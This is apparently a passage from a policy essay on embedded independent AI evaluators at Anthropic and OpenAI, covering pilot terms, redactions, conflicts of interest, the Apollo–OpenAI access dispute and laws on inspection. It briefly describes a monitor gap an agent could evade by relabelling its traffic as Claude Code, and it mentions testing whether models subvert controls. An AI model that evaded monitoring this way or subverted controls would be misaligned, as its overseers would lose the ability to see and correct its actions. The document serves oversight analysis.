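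Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of those downgrades. More banks failed in states where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some states had fewer resources. So examiners can be too lenient without being corrupt, for example because they worry about what a harsh rating would do to local borrowers.

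The evidence that working at a bank makes examiners lenient is less systematic. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for an internal report on its failures before the financial crisis. He found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. One person told him that examiners began to take the bank's side within three weeks of arriving. The interviews show that some staff saw the problem, but not how common it was or how many bad decisions it caused.

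Banks took more risk after a US regulator closed its nearby field offices, so keeping supervisors away from banks isn't an obvious solution. It is probably better to let some people work closely with the company and have others check their conclusions. The alternating examinations do this to some extent, as does the Bank of Italy when it sends inspectors from Rome to join local staff.

### The terms of the pilots

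Anthropic has named three outside evaluators and OpenAI has named four, with METR on both lists. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR has six people at Anthropic and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a term with no clear public statement about that pilot.

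| Evaluator | Staff and length | Scope | Payment | Publication and redaction | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments | – | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic could redact non-public information in the November reports | – |
| Accenture at Anthropic | – | Testing of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | – | – |
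| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone could detect it | – | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's shared protocol |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Models' internals during training | – | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | OpenAI's shared protocol |
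| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a test of monitors is also planned | – | – | OpenAI's shared protocol |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | None | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of its foundation's board |

The dashes make it hard for outsiders to judge the arrangements, though they don't prove that the terms are bad. Accenture's case matters most because of the money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. That's a fair explanation for some of the gaps, but a company can publish its own contract terms without a standard.

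Transluce has given the fullest account of how its findings will be reported. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This lets the committee learn about problems without relying on the managers responsible for the models, which is useful if it is willing to overrule them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

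### What a company can keep out of a report

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of an outsider publishing something a company had played down. Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI had considerably sped up its research but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

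Anthropic's statement was consistent with its central estimate. Anthropic had also told METR that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it had some reason to stay below two. But a reader of the public version could easily have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its pace than it was. METR could correct this because it had read both versions, and it could have done so without being on site.

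In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for risks from automated research. The threshold is meant to make the company act before the danger is serious, so being slightly too optimistic about whether models have crossed it can matter even when the present risk is low.

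METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

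Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If the report described how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, competitors could copy the methods and speed up too, and Anthropic's chief executive had just argued that the whole industry should slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose each one served. Nor can they check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator might have read it differently.

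A company could reduce this problem by letting another evaluator read the unredacted report and state publicly whether it agrees. That would cost much less than a second assessment and, provided the reviewer could keep the evidence secret, wouldn't reveal it to competitors. It would be particularly useful when the public version omits most of the evidence.

Some of the terms at OpenAI would keep conclusions, as well as evidence, from the public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, the board committee would learn about it, but the public would have to rely on OpenAI to disclose it.

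Apollo Research faces a different limit. Mowshowitz quotes its explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be wrong or may be discussing something outside their own work. But under Apollo's terms, the Hugging Face investigators would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or their own evidence before publishing the researcher's remark about training agents to collaborate.

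Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's presence might also lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't access. A rule that OpenAI must confirm what employees say could make this worse if employees expect managers to ask who said it.

### When companies revise what they said

Companies sometimes change their reports because of outside reviews. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one written in anticipation of Anthropic's changes, and promised another update if Anthropic's final wording affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to before Anthropic made changes, which they couldn't easily do with METR's 2025 review of Anthropic.

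It's harder to tell whether a company has acted on findings than whether they were published. During its test of Anthropic's agent monitors in March 2026, METR found that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By changing one setting, an agent could relabel its traffic and avoid monitoring entirely. A promise to fix this would be weak evidence of a fix unless someone retested it by relabelling traffic the same way.

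Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with continuous access could follow repairs through to completion. They propose public reports listing the recommendations a company hasn't yet addressed, and they also want the company to provide a timetable for addressing them. Silicon Valley Bank's failure to fix its problems is a good argument for a timetable, because even a supervisor with legal powers let the number of unresolved findings grow to 31. An evaluator without such powers could at least show the public which deadlines a company had missed.

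### Jobs, money and independence

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is sensible but difficult to apply in a small field where evaluators and companies hire from the same group of people.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard's checklist covers anyone working on an evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor, but not people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or expect to join it.

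One person who worked on METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR went beyond what that question required by disclosing the talks in its account of the process, but a reader who looked only at the answer would have missed an important conflict. Bak-Coleman also points out that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

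Other fields have simple ways to handle conflicts of interest. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose relevant interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let experts with certain company ties discuss medical guidelines but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. AI evaluators could do the same, letting someone with a possible job offer explain how a system works but not decide whether it is safe. Excluding everyone with a recent tie would be safer in theory, but it might leave too few people who understand the systems.

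OpenAI's protocol for the pilots has provisions on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which deal with individuals' conflicts of interest. An evaluator's wish to be invited back is harder to deal with, because every evaluator without a legal right of access has it. The Hugging Face investigators admitted to a similar concern. I don't think any disclosure form can remove that pressure, but an evaluator can reduce it by working with several companies, so that losing access to one doesn't threaten the whole organisation.

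Evaluators' financial arrangements create different conflicts. Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest off the evaluation. Companies also pay their own auditors in ordinary accounting, but being paid by the client still gives an evaluator a reason to keep the client happy. Transluce avoids this by taking no payment for its pilot.

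Accenture has a larger conflict of interest. It helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A harsh public finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Its experience with business customers may help it notice problems that a small nonprofit would miss, but Accenture shouldn't be the main check on whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

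Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds one, but wouldn't bar the arrangement for that reason. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks the OpenAI work looks much like contract research, which seems right because it is mainly for OpenAI's staff. The work could still make the models safer, but it gives the public less assurance than an assessment designed to verify OpenAI's claims.

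### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

By early December 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly disputing what access they had agreed on. Apollo had said the terms fell short of its own standard, according to EconoTimes. Alex Meinke then complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work to part of one model's training.

OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company had acted on safety as well as talking about it. Von Arx's group, Nightingale, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and wasn't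 enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the announcement. OpenAI's promise of "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage is vague, but OpenAI also listed training data, records of interventions during training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and it named four claims for Apollo to assess. One is that models haven't tried to subvert controls during internal use, which Apollo can't check by looking at part of one training run. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI needs to widen the access or drop some of the claims.

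OpenAI defends itself by saying that embedded evaluation is new. It told NPR that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were already getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators without being forced to, but doesn't think the pilots fulfil Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than Altman's promise.

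The dispute also shows why evaluators want the right to describe the limits they work under. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and says that OpenAI's agreement to it was essential. Without that agreement, Apollo might have had to choose between staying silent and leaving. Instead, it can put public pressure on OpenAI while the talks continue. Such pressure might persuade a company that has promised openness, but it can't force the company to hand over files.

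### Who can demand access

US law gives national bank examiners the power to examine all of a bank's affairs. No AI evaluator in the 2026 pilots has comparable power, and the laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to produce documents.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to granting a power of inspection. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the company's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

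The EU power has two limits for the problems that embedded evaluators study. It gives access to the model and related technical material, but doesn't clearly give anyone the right to work in the company's offices or read its internal messages. It also covers only models that a company has placed on the EU market, so a research model used internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, may well fall outside it.

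California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their models but relies on what the companies report. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't require companies to give evaluators access, so the state may have trouble detecting omissions in the summaries.

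SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, which could bring out information that no evaluator knew to request. But it covers only employees whose work involves managing critical safety risks, so it probably doesn't protect an embedded evaluator who works for somebody else. That evaluator would have to rely on the contract with the company, which may include a duty of confidentiality.

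Illinois goes further on audits. Charnock and colleagues report that the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a third party audit their compliance with the law every year. Annual audits would be too infrequent to keep up with a company whose monitoring changes every few months, and an auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety framework without judging whether the framework is any good. The company also chooses the auditor. Still, a company that must be audited every year can't stop inviting outsiders after a bad report, as it can with the voluntary pilots.

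Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, so it gives nobody a right to enter a company or see its records.
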